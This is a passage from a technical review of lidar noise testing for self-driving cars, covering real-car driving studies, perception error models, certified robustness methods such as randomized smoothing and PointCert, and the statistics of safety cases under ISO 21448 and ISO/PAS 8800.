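The study's text and table number the lidar levels in opposite directions. In the text, uniform noise fails at "intensity 1", which is last in the table's list of outcomes. Testing started at the highest level and stopped after a pass, so the table makes sense only if its outcomes run from lowest to highest, as they do above. The text also lists MultiCorrupt's thinning as passing at all levels, although the car drove only at the highest.

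### Why retention did not predict the failures

Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that brief gaps in detection caused many of the failures. During the drives, they saw vehicles vanish and reappear in successive scans. In runs without a failure, the software still detected at least 94% of vehicles within 5 m on average. At 94%, it would miss three detections in 50. If those three misses were of the same parked car in consecutive scans, the gap would last 0.6 seconds at five scans per second, and the test car would travel 3.3 m.

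False obstacles are another possible cause. The retention rate does not include them, so it can stay at 100% even if noise adds ten false obstacles. Impulse noise moves scattered points off their surfaces, and the software could group these into new obstacles, whereas thinning cannot put points into empty space. The study did not count false obstacles, and its other results fit this explanation only partly. Three of the four corruptions that passed at the highest level only delete points, but beam loss, the narrower field of view and the milder thinning also only delete points, and they failed at that level.

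The car crashed with the milder kind of thinning, which removes at most 30% of the lidar points, but passed with MultiCorrupt's, which removes up to 90%. Heavier thinning is unlikely to be safer, so chance or changing conditions on the street may have determined some of the outcomes.

Lambertenghi and colleagues appear to have driven most conditions only once. They count 119 drives for the camera and lidar corruptions together, about one for each corruption and level tested, and mention three repeats per condition only for a separate experiment on retraining the camera system. If the car passes a single drive, its true failure rate could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence. The contrast between impulse noise and thinning is based on four drives. The study used three normal drives as a reference path, but it doesn't report how often the lidar system fails without any corruption.

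Added delay could also have contributed to some failures. For several types of corruption, corrupting only the points on objects took over 100 milliseconds, because the software first had to find the objects in the clean scan. At 20 km/h, the car travels about 0.6 m in 100 milliseconds. Delay cannot explain the impulse noise results, because that corruption added only about 1 millisecond. The car also passed with patches cut out, despite a delay of 114 milliseconds.

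The lidar system did not use a neural network, which is the biggest limit on what the study shows about them. It removed the ground points, grouped the remaining points by how close together they were, and drew a box around each group. A trained detector might ignore stray points that this method turns into an obstacle, or fail where simple grouping works. The drives also used only one car on one 450 m street without junctions or pedestrian crossings. The study is good evidence that retention on recorded data can mislead a tester, but not that impulse noise is more dangerous than thinning for cars in general.

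### When noise slows the software down

Noise can delay a car's response even if the detector finds every object. Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *ADPerf*, altered fewer than 670 points per scan to make detectors report more objects, since extra boxes take time to process. They tested PointPillars in Apollo and CenterPoint in Autoware, another open-source driving system. The changes raised average detection time by up to 11.5 milliseconds and the share of dropped scans by 9%.

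At 50 km/h, a car travels only 16 cm in 11.5 milliseconds. But if a system discards any scan that takes more than 100 milliseconds to process, a small delay can remove a whole scan, and the car travels 1.4 m in those 100 milliseconds. The altered scans came from a search for slow cases, so they aren't evidence of how often ordinary noise has this effect. Testers can check for it with little extra work by recording processing time along with accuracy during a noise sweep.

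### Perception error models

Driving a real car into parked vehicles is slow and expensive, and simulating every laser pulse takes a lot of computing power. A perception error model replaces the sensor and the detector. It takes the true list of objects from a simulator, adds errors like those the real system makes, and passes the result to the planner. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes an early version that used hand-chosen errors.

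In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) instead learned the errors from data. They ran Apollo's perception software on nuScenes recordings and compared its output with the labels. Their model divides the area around the car into 30° sectors and 10 m rings, with four levels of visibility in each cell. For every cell, it learns how an object switches between detected and missed, and how far off its position is when detected.

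Two probabilities describe the switching. Let p be the chance that the system misses an object it has just detected, and q the chance that it recovers an object it has just missed. Then:

- share of time missed = p / (p + q)
- average length of a gap = 1 / q steps

The system misses the object 20% of the time both with p = 0.2 and q = 0.8 and with p = 0.025 and q = 0.1, but the average gap in detection is 1.25 steps in the first case and ten steps in the second. The chance that a gap lasts at least ten steps rises from about one in two million to 39%. The model can therefore distinguish two systems that have the same detection rate but would drive very differently.

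Piazzoni and colleagues modelled the errors of a camera, a lidar, and a combination of camera, lidar and radar, and ran the Apollo driving software in simulation with each model. In one scenario, a pedestrian stepped into the road. With the camera model, the car came within 1 m of the pedestrian in 99.2% of 500 runs. The camera system detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but its position errors were so large that the software did not recognise the coming collision. With the other two models, the car never came that close. Zero failures in 500 runs rules out a failure rate above about 0.6% at 95% confidence, provided that the error model is right.

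That condition rests on several assumptions:

- **No false detections.** The model changes only objects that exist, so it can't test the effect of ghost points or fog.
- **No memory beyond the last step.** An object missed for ten steps is as likely to reappear as one missed for a single step. If a dark car stays invisible until it is close, the model makes its gaps too short.
- **Independent position errors.** The model draws a new error at each step, so an offset from poor calibration, which would persist, looks like jitter.
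- **Coarse timing.** The nuScenes labels are half a second apart, so the training data can't show gaps of one or two scans.

To study sensor noise, a tester could add noise to recorded drives at several levels, run the detector, and fit a separate error model to the results at each level. Simulating thousands of drives per level would then be practical. Piazzoni and colleagues recommend checking each model by comparing how the car behaves with the model and with the real perception system. If the model was trained on real data, this requires physical tests. Comparing only the size and distribution of the errors is easier but less convincing.

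Any closed-loop test also needs runs with perfect detection, because planners can fail even when detection is perfect. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave two planners the true list of objects and tested each in 16-second drives. One completed 89.7% of the drives without a failure such as a collision or leaving the road, and the other completed only 56.8%. Testing the second planner only with a noisy detector would make the noise seem responsible for many failures that happen without it.

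## What a mathematical robustness certificate covers

Noise sweeps and driving tests check a limited number of noisy situations, so a detector could still fail in one that nobody tried. A robustness certificate is a proof, either exact or with a stated confidence, that no input change up to a certain size can change an output. Most certificates for point clouds apply to networks that classify a single object, and few apply to detectors.

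### Average, worst-case and safety claims

Claims about noise can sound alike but need different evidence:

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average | With 3 cm of random range noise, the detector finds 95% of pedestrians | A test on many noisy scans |
| Worst-case | No shift of up to 3 cm per point makes the detector lose this pedestrian | A certificate for this scan |
| Safety | The car rarely endangers pedestrians | Evidence about the whole car and the roads it uses |

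A certificate proves only the worst-case claim, which good average results don't imply. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian only when all 12 lidar points on them shift away from the sensor. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, this happens on average once in 4,096 scans, and a test with 1,000 noisy copies has a 78% chance of finding no failure. But a calibration offset could shift all 12 points that way in every scan. Statistical guarantees from held-out data also concern averages, so they would not rule out this failure either.

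A certificate doesn't prove that the output is correct. If the detector misses a pedestrian in the clean scan, a certificate can prove that it will also miss them under any noise the certificate covers. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of labelled test examples for which the output is both correct and certified. Even a certified, correct detection doesn't make the car safe, because the tracker, predictor or planner can still fail.

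### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing turns a test with random noise into a worst-case guarantee, and it works with a network of any design. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe the procedure for a classifier, which is a network that gives each input one label:

1. Choose σ, the standard deviation of the smoothing noise.
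2. Run 100 noisy copies of the input through the network and note the most common label.
3. Run another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many get that label.
4. Use the count to calculate p, a lower limit on the label's true share, with 99.9% confidence.
5. If p is above one half, output the label and the radius R. Otherwise, give no answer.

The radius is:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It is 0 for a probability of 50% and about 2 for 97.7%. The majority label is then guaranteed to stay the same under any change to the input with a length below R. This length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every coordinate of every point.

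With smoothing noise of 10 cm, the results are:

| Copies with the majority label | p | Radius R |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 2 cm |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 13 cm |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 23 cm |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 38 cm |

The proof considers the least robust network that could have given the majority label the same share of votes, p. That network separates the labels with a flat boundary at right angles to the change in the input. A change of length d lowers the majority label's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The share reaches one half when d equals the certified radius R. Every other network with the same p keeps at least as large a share after a change of the same length.

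Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius, because 100,000 copies aren't enough to prove that p is exactly 1. The best possible lower limit on p is 0.001 to the power of 1/100,000, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would raise the radius only to about 4.3σ.

### Why the radius rarely covers ordinary range noise

A radius of 23 cm limits the total change over all points, measured as the square root of the sum of their squared movements. One point could move almost 23 cm if the others stayed still. If all 1,024 points on an object moved equally far, each could move only 23/√1,024 ≈ 0.7 cm, which is less than a lidar's 3 cm precision.

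Random noise with standard deviation s in each coordinate typically has a total length of s√(3N) for N points. The table compares this length with the largest possible radius, 3.8σ.

| Points | Typical length of the noise | Largest s that fits within the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6s | 0.64σ |
| 1,024 | 55s | 0.07σ |
| 100,000 | 548s | 0.007σ |

Noise along the beam adds only one error per point, so the combined error across a scan has a typical length of s√N, where s is the range noise and N is the number of points. For a scan of 100,000 points with 3 cm of range noise, that is 9.5 m. To cover an error of that length, a tester would need to add smoothing noise of at least 2.5 m in every coordinate, which would make a pedestrian unrecognisable.

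More points don't always make certification harder. Cohen and colleagues argue that high-resolution images remain recognisable under stronger noise, which allows a larger σ. The same can be true of a single object with many lidar points. But in a full scan, most of the extra points lie on the road and other objects, so they do little to help the network recognise one pedestrian. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it must allow for any point in the scan affecting the result.

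A network can resist random noise far larger than its certified radius. The network from the proof has a simpler boundary than real networks, but it shows how this can happen. Its boundary is flat and lies 23 cm from the input. Noise of 3 cm per coordinate on 1,024 points has a typical total length of 166 cm, seven times the radius, but most of that movement runs parallel to the boundary. The part perpendicular to it has a standard deviation of only 3 cm, so the chance of crossing the boundary is less than one in a trillion.

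For ordinary random noise, the vote count in step 3 can be more informative than the radius. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies with 10 cm of noise get the right label, the network has passed a test with noise much stronger than 3 cm. The radius additionally covers rare patterns of small changes.

### Computing cost and the smoothed model

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection. A lidar detector that takes 40 milliseconds per scan, about the speed of the smaller PointRCNN described earlier, would need 67 minutes to process 100,000 copies of one scan. Certifying the 3,769 KITTI scans used in the SORBET tests would take about 175 days on the same hardware.

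The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model, which takes a vote over noisy copies of each input. A car that runs the original network once per scan doesn't have the guarantee. Making a prediction takes fewer copies than certifying one, but with 100 copies, the smoothed ImageNet model returned no prediction for 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, this fell to 1%. At 40 milliseconds each, processing 100 copies one after another would take 4 seconds, during which the lidar would complete about 40 scans. Running the copies in parallel would require far more computing power.

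*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies slowness as the main weakness of randomized smoothing and proposes choosing the number of noisy copies separately for each input, so that easy inputs need fewer.

Stronger smoothing noise lowers accuracy. The ImageNet model with the best certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of images correctly, and 49% were both correct and certified at that radius. For the best model at a radius of 3, those figures were 44% and 12%.

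### Passing bounds through the network

Bound propagation gives a guarantee for the original network, without random samples. It starts with the range of possible values for each input and calculates the range of possible outputs for each layer. For example, if a is between 0.9 and 1.1 and b is between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2a − b is between 1.2 and 1.8. If the correct label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest possible score, no input within the starting ranges can change the result.

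The ranges calculated for a network's values are often too wide. For example, if a value with a range 0.2 wide is subtracted from itself, the answer is always zero, but treating the two copies as unrelated gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. These errors grow from layer to layer. A failed proof therefore shows only that the method could not rule out a failure by the network.

In *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021), Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues reduced this problem by tracking how values depend on one another. They certified PointNet, an early network that reads points directly, on computer models of objects such as tables and aeroplanes. They proved that 95.7% of the correctly classified 64-point objects would keep their label under any rotation of up to 60° either way around the vertical axis. They split the rotation into 2° steps to get ranges this tight.

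Larger point clouds were harder to certify. Without splitting, the share certified for rotations of up to 3° fell from 93.5% with 64 points to 37.1% with 1,024. PointNet takes the maximum of each feature over all points, and that maximum becomes harder to bound tightly as the number of points grows.

The same study also let every point move independently by up to 0.01 in each coordinate, after scaling the object to fit inside a sphere of radius 1. For a car 4 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, that limit is about 2.3 cm. The table shows results for 64 points. The certified share counts only objects that the network classified correctly.

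| Training | Accuracy | Certified share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.7% | 0.0% |
| On deliberately difficult shifts | 84.4% | 22.2% |
| With bounds included in training | 77.6% | 91.4% |

The network had its highest certified share after training designed for certification, but its accuracy was 8 percentage points lower. That training also worked on point clouds of 2,048 points, with an accuracy of 77.4% and a certified share of 94.9%, so large point clouds do not rule out this method.

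A limit on the error at each point suits range noise much better than a limit on the total length of the error vector. To contain every error in 99% of scans, the limit must be about 4.4 standard deviations for 1,024 points and 5.3 for 100,000. If the range noise has a standard deviation of 3 cm, those limits are 13 cm and 16 cm. Even the smaller limit is almost six times the shift that Lorenz and colleagues certified for a car-sized object.

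Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, also limit how far each point can move. Their method groups points by role in the object's overall shape, classifies each group and takes a majority vote. They argue that smoothing is unreliable for point clouds because a small shift can change which points a network samples or discards as outliers. This objection is too broad, because the smoothing proof allows for any network and still holds if the noise enters before sampling and outlier removal and the number of input points stays the same. Like the earlier methods, theirs classifies single objects.

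### Limiting the number of changed points

Limiting the total length of the perturbation or the shift of each point does not cover spurious returns and dropout, because these change the number of points. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) instead limits how many points can change and lets the changed points go anywhere. It classifies many small random samples of the points and takes a majority vote.

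For objects with 2,048 points, PointGuard classified 10,000 samples of 16 points each. If 30 points change, a sample has a 79% chance of containing none of them. At worst, the other 21% all switch from the correct label to the runner-up. The correct label still wins if it originally led by more than 42 percentage points, for example by 72% to 28%. The method certified 69.7% of test objects against any change to 30 points.

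Gaussian smoothing certified none under the same conditions. The objects fit in a cube 2 units wide, so a point could move up to 3.5 units, from one corner to the opposite one. The comparison used smoothing noise of σ = 0.5, so even a radius of 3.8σ is only 1.9 units, too short to cover one such move.

PointGuard's certified accuracy was 73.4% with 50 points deleted, 64.3% with 100 and 53.5% with 150. KITTI-C's mildest dropout removes 6% of points, or about 123 from a cloud of 2,048, so these certified results cover only the low end of the benchmark's dropout range. The method also can't do much for the average nuScenes pedestrian, who is represented by 12 points, fewer than PointGuard uses in a single sample.

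*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removes the random sampling. It assigns every point to one of 400 groups using a hash function, which turns the point's coordinates into an apparently random number. The network classifies each group, and the majority label becomes the final prediction. An added or deleted point affects one group, and a moved point affects at most two, the one it leaves and the one it joins.

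Suppose 300 groups vote for "car" and 60 for the runner-up. Each affected group can cut the lead of 240 by two if it switches to the runner-up. Unless the vote ties, the label is safe against 120 added or deleted points, or 60 moved ones. This guarantee has no chance of error because nothing is random, whereas with randomized smoothing at 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in 1,000 could be wrong. PointCert certified 79% of test objects against changes to 50 of their 10,000 points.

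These methods work for a few stray points from interference or reflections, but not for range noise, which moves almost every point. With PointCert, even a 1 mm shift can put a point in a different group. Range noise therefore counts as a change to the whole point cloud, however small the shifts are.

### Smoothing over rotations and offsets

A calibration error can move thousands of points, but a single angle may describe it. Chu, Li and Li (2022), in *TPC*, therefore smooth over random rotations instead of random errors in every coordinate, so the length of the error doesn't grow with the number of points. For rotation around a fixed axis, the formula for R stays the same, but σ and R are now angles. If σ is 10° and p is 0.989, the guarantee covers rotations of up to 23°, whether the object has 100 points or 100,000.

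For rotations around any axis, TPC checks a grid of rotations and proves that the predicted label can't change between them. It certified 69.2% of test objects for every rotation of up to 10°, at 99.9% confidence. For rotations of up to 3° around the vertical axis, its certified accuracy with 1,024 points was 90.5%, compared with 32.3% for the bound propagation of Lorenz and colleagues. The gap doesn't come only from tighter mathematics, because the networks were trained differently and TPC's guarantee applies to a smoothed model.

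Chu and colleagues also certified robustness to general changes in the points. For changes with a total length of 0.1, certified accuracy rose from 61.9% with 16 points to 77.3% with 256, which supports the argument that more points on a single object can help. But on a car-sized object, 0.1 corresponds to only about 23 cm in total, or 1.5 cm per point if all 256 move equally.

The same mathematics would work for a constant range offset, because offsets along the beam add up. With σ = 5 cm and p = 0.989, the radius would be 11 cm, which would cover the ATX's rated accuracy of ±5 cm if all its range error were a shared offset. A tester would still have to treat independent scatter separately.

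### From single objects to detected boxes

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends smoothing to systems that draw 3D boxes from lidar and camera data. A box's position can take any value, so a majority vote doesn't work, and *COMMIT* uses the median result over many noisy copies of the input. If the input changes by a length of σ/2, the new median must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original results. *COMMIT* calculates such a range for each of the box's position, size and angle values, then finds the lowest IoU that any box within those ranges could have with the true box.

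The researchers tested this in the CARLA simulator with a single vehicle in front of the test car. They checked whether each detector would keep its confidence above 0.8 and its IoU above 0.5 for every turn of that vehicle within a set range. The table shows the certified share of 62 scenes. All four detectors met both criteria in every scene before the vehicle turned.

| Detector | Sensors | Confidence, up to 10° | Confidence, up to 30° | IoU, up to 10° | IoU, up to 30° |
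|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 75.8% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Lidar and camera | 88.7% | 50.0% | 100% | 53.2% |
| Focals Conv | Lidar and camera | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros have different causes. The smoothed SECOND actually fell below the confidence threshold at some angle in every scene. Focals Conv kept an IoU above 0.5 in all 62 scenes at every angle tested up to 10°, but the bound was too loose to prove it. At up to 15°, its boxes actually failed in every scene.

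Huang and colleagues also varied the distance to the vehicle between 10 and 15 m. They certified CLOCs in 61.3% of scenes for confidence and 48.4% for IoU, but couldn't certify SECOND in any scene for either measure. Focals Conv, which combines sensors as CLOCs does, also scored zero on both, so combining sensors doesn't guarantee a better result.

The guarantee depends on an assumption that the researchers could not prove. They divided the rotation into steps of 0.1° and assumed that, within each step, the data differ most between the two ends. They published a check of this assumption only for camera images. Lidar data might change less smoothly, because a beam can suddenly miss the edge of a turning vehicle and hit the background. Their formulas also represent the point cloud as a fixed number of points.

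*COMMIT* shows that certificates for 3D boxes are possible, but its certificates cover changes in the scene, not range noise, fog or dropout in the sensor data. Certifying the full 60° range took 600,000 noisy runs per scene, or almost seven hours at 40 milliseconds per run.

### What a full scan adds

A street scene contains many objects, and each needs its own guarantee. If a tester certifies 20 boxes with 99.9% confidence each, the chance that at least one guarantee is wrong can be as high as 2%. The method also has to match boxes between noisy copies, which is difficult when two pedestrians stand close together. Guarantees for existing objects don't rule out false boxes, so the tester would need a separate proof that the detector reports no obstacles in empty space.

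Bound propagation is also harder for detectors that divide space into cells. Suppose the cells are 10 cm wide and each point can move up to 3 cm along one axis. On average, 60% of the points are close enough to a cell boundary to cross it. For a car with 100 points, that allows 2⁶⁰ arrangements, or about a billion billion. The method must cover all of them with one set of ranges, which can become too wide to be useful. Smoothing avoids this problem because it treats the network as a black box.

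Real conditions also combine changes that current certificates treat separately. Fog, for example, can move, delete and dim points in the same scan. Separate guarantees for small shifts and for 50 deleted points don't imply a guarantee for both at once.

Sometimes a detector's box should move with the lidar points. If a lidar's mount turns by 0.5°, a car 50 m away appears 44 cm to the side of its true position. A box drawn correctly around the displaced points has an IoU of only about 0.61 with a true box 1.8 m wide, below KITTI's threshold of 0.7. No certificate can guarantee an IoU of 0.7 in that case unless the system has other information about the car's position.

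Someone must also choose limits on the sensor errors that the certificate covers. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so any limit leaves out some possible errors. For fog or reflections, there is no agreed limit on how many points can change or how far they can move. A certificate with a convenient but arbitrary limit can be mathematically correct and still give little information about how the detector will perform on the road.

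Recent work has not closed these gaps. *LipSSD* (2026) briefly reviews certified object detection, and none of its three examples uses lidar. One certified a runway detector on image crops of 128 × 128 pixels. Another, the median smoothing that *COMMIT* builds on, ran the network 2,000 times for each smoothed detection. *LipSSD* limits how much a change in the input can change a detector's output, but it doesn't provide a certified detector.

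### What certificates offer that sampling cannot

A certificate covers every possible change within its limit, including patterns that random tests would almost never produce. If a detector detects correctly in all of a million randomly noisy copies of a scan, its failure rate under that noise is below about three in a million, at 95% confidence. But even if each of 1,024 points could move only 1 cm forwards or backwards, a million samples would cover practically none of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible combinations.

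*PointCert* reports that changing just one of an object's 10,000 points can substantially reduce an ordinary classifier's accuracy if a search algorithm chooses the change. A network can therefore pass many random tests and still fail on inputs close to the tested ones. Because sensor noise isn't chosen to cause errors, these results don't show how often a car would encounter such failures.

Certificates also help when a tester doesn't know how the errors in different points are related. A guarantee that holds when every point moves by up to 5 cm covers independent scatter, a shared offset and any mixture of the two, as long as no point's total error exceeds 5 cm. A tester running a noise sweep might never try the pattern that a real fault produces.

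For now, certificates are most practical for errors that one or two numbers can describe, such as a constant range offset or a small rotation of the sensor. A smoothed detector could have a useful guarantee against these without the penalty that comes with separate errors in thousands of points. The developer would still have to show that the extra computing time and any loss of accuracy on clean scans don't create a greater risk than the fault itself.

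## Judging what a noise test adds to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers break the main claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. A noise test can support a few of those smaller claims, and an assessor has to work out which ones and how strongly.

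### What the standards require

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but a sensor or algorithm isn't good enough for the situation, such as when fog blinds a working lidar. A different standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electronics and software, such as a failing receiver. The same noise sweep can be used for both standards, since its low levels represent a working sensor and its high levels a faulty one.

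An assessor needs two terms from ISO 21448. A triggering condition is a specific circumstance, such as dense fog, that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. An acceptance criterion states how much risk may remain. Patel and Jung (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that developers must look for triggering conditions and evaluate how the system responds to them.

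The standard also divides driving scenarios into four areas, by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes the goal as reducing the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. A noise test provides evidence about the known ones, because someone has to think of a type of noise before simulating it.

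ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components. Developers derive safety requirements for the component, link them to requirements for its data, test it alone and as part of the larger system, and monitor it after release. They consider robustness to disturbed inputs, among other properties. If the component meets its requirements for only some inputs, such as a detector that works in clear air but not in fog, they must report this to the developers of the surrounding system.

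Neither standard appears to set a pass mark for lidar noise. ISO describes ISO 21448 as a general argument framework with guidance. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) require a module that checks the car's location to lose less than 1% of its accuracy under set GPS errors, camera noise and moderate weather. But they chose that figure themselves to show how to write a requirement. A developer who wants to call a noise result a pass has to choose a limit and justify it from the acceptance criterion for the whole car.

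### From a vehicle target to a detector target

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) say in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* that that justification is the hard part. They describe the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already divided the vehicle's risk target into measurable targets for its components. ISO 21448 suggests such a division for highly automated cars, but they find it vague about how to do it. They also could not see how to validate a safety concept under ISO 26262 when the sensors are noisy.

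Their alternative is to estimate how often each part fails and calculate the risk of the whole. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a lidar and a radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake if two or more sensors fail together:

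p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

Testing the complete car as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, which is 100 times as many.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a first analysis. Weather can make them fail together. If dense fog blinds both the camera and the lidar in one encounter in 10,000, the car fails at least that often, about nine times the calculated rate. A noise test on the lidar alone can't show how often both sensors fail at once.

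### How much a run without failures proves

Suppose a tester runs a detector on n independent scans and finds no failures, such as a missed pedestrian in the car's lane. If the true failure probability per scan is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of about:

p = 3/n

For the 3,769 scans in KITTI's validation set, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.0008 per scan, or about 29 failures per hour at ten scans a second. One failure in the test would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, and two to 6.3/n, where n is the number of scans.

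Abbaspour and colleagues give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of a vehicle-level target. At 50 km/h, a lidar makes 720 scans per kilometre. If every missed pedestrian counted as an undesired event, the target would allow about 1.4 failures per billion scans. The upper limit that a perfect result on KITTI places on the failure rate is more than half a million times higher than that.

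Even the figure of 29 per hour is too optimistic, because neighbouring scans show the same road users and so aren't independent. Patel and Jung report that the 3,769 scans come from only 45 drives. A standard approximation for the number of independent scans is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of scans per drive, about 84, and ρ is the correlation between failures in the same drive.

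| Correlation ρ | Effective number of scans | Upper limit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,769 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 406 | 270 |
| 0.5 | 89 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 45 | 2,400 |

A tester who finds no failures can't estimate ρ from the test itself. The cautious choice is to count each drive as one trial. Even that can overcount independent trials, because several drives may come from the same car on the same day.

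Making many noisy copies of each scan doesn't solve the problem, because the copies show the same streets and pedestrians as the original. With 100 copies of each scan, the tester has 376,900 results, and the formula seems to give a limit of 0.3 failures per hour. But suppose the detector fails under noise only when a pedestrian stands close to a hedge, which occurs in one scene in 5,000. Even a set of 3,769 independent scenes has a 47% chance of containing no such case, however many copies the tester makes.

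### Why a missed object is not yet a hazard

Under a limit of 29 missed pedestrians per hour, many of the misses would not be dangerous, because they would be too brief to matter or involve people outside the car's path. In the real-car study described earlier, lost detections predicted crashes poorly.

A rough calculation separates the factors:

hazards per hour = E × G × F

E is the number of times per hour that someone enters the car's path, G is the chance that the detector misses them for long enough to matter, and F is the chance that the rest of the system fails to compensate. If E is 0.01, G is 0.001 and F is 0.1, their product is one hazard per million hours. A noise test on recorded drives can help estimate G. It provides no evidence about E and little about F, which depends on the other sensors and the planner.

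All three factors need to describe the same condition. Suppose a detector fails in 0.1% of clear encounters and 20% of those in dense fog, and one encounter in 1,000 happens in dense fog. The overall failure rate is then 0.12%, hardly worse than in clear weather. An average over all driving would hide the 20% failure rate in fog, so an assessor should ask for the results under each triggering condition.

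### Guarantees set on held-out data

Developers can also use labelled data to set a safety margin or a rejection threshold with a statistical guarantee. Conformal prediction is a common method. Suppose a developer has 99 labelled cars that were not part of the training data and wants a margin that covers the position error for 90% of new cars:

1. Measure how far each predicted box is from the true position.
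2. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 0.4 m.
4. Tell the planner that each car may be up to 0.4 m from its predicted position.

If the next car comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This argument works for any network and any distribution of errors.

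The guarantee has two weaknesses in this use. It is an average, so a margin that covers 97.5% of nearby cars and only 22.5% of distant ones still covers 90% overall if nine cars in ten are nearby. It also applies only to cars the detector finds, since a missed car has no predicted box to measure.

Learn then Test sets a threshold, which Patel and Jung use to reject detections that the system is too uncertain about and so limit the share of false ones among those it accepts. The developer chooses the limit, say 1%, and a list of possible thresholds before looking at the data. The developer then runs a statistical test on each threshold in order, starting with the strictest, stops at the first one that fails, and uses the last one that passed. The true share of false detections then stays within the limit with a chosen confidence, such as 95%.

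Both methods require calibration data that resembles the data the car will encounter, so a threshold set using clear-weather data has no guarantee in fog.

### Moving a threshold to another condition

In an October 2026 study, Patel and Jung tested whether such a threshold still keeps its limit after conditions change. They trained groups of four PointPillars networks on KITTI and nuScenes and kept a detection only if at least three of the four networks agreed on it. Their two measures of uncertainty were how much the networks' boxes disagreed and how low the networks' confidence was.

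The study compared near with far cars, clear weather with rain, and KITTI with nuScenes. The rain data were recorded, not simulated. Patel and Jung chose each threshold under one condition and tested it unchanged under the other. They set limits in advance on the share of false detections in each scan, averaged over scans, with targets of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% and exploratory limits of 5% and 10%. Each test had three possible results: the limit holds, it doesn't hold, or the data are inconclusive.

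The answer depended on what counted as one independent trial:

| | Each scan is a trial | Each recorded drive or scene is a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with a definite result | 168 of 240 | 5 of 240 |
| Limits shown not to hold | Some, after changes of distance, weather and dataset | None |
| Limits shown to hold | Some at 1% and above | Only at 10%, on nuScenes |

When results were counted by scan, applying a threshold chosen on nuScenes to KITTI broke the 1% limit in all five random divisions of the data. Applying a threshold at a different distance broke it in some divisions. Applying a clear-weather threshold in rain broke only the exploratory limits. In one such test, a threshold chosen to keep false detections below 10% gave about 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain.

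Scans from the same drive aren't independent, so these results overstate the evidence. When Patel and Jung counted whole drives or scenes instead, the datasets were too small to settle any question about the target limits. At a 1% limit, choosing a threshold takes at least 299 independent trials and testing it takes 368, even if none contains a false detection. At a 0.1% limit, choosing the threshold alone takes 2,995. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes, 24 of them in daytime rain.

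Some thresholds still met the 1% limit when moved to a new condition, but only by rejecting most of the correct car detections; they accepted at most 29%. Thresholds chosen under the new condition did little better, accepting a median of at most 33%. A scan with no accepted detections counts as having no false ones, so a system that rejects everything would pass. An assessor should therefore also ask for a limit on missed objects.

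AUROC, a common summary score, also did not reveal the problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false detection looks more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table lists three moves after which a limit no longer held, with each scan counted as a trial.

| Move | AUROC before and after | Share of false detections before and after |
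|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
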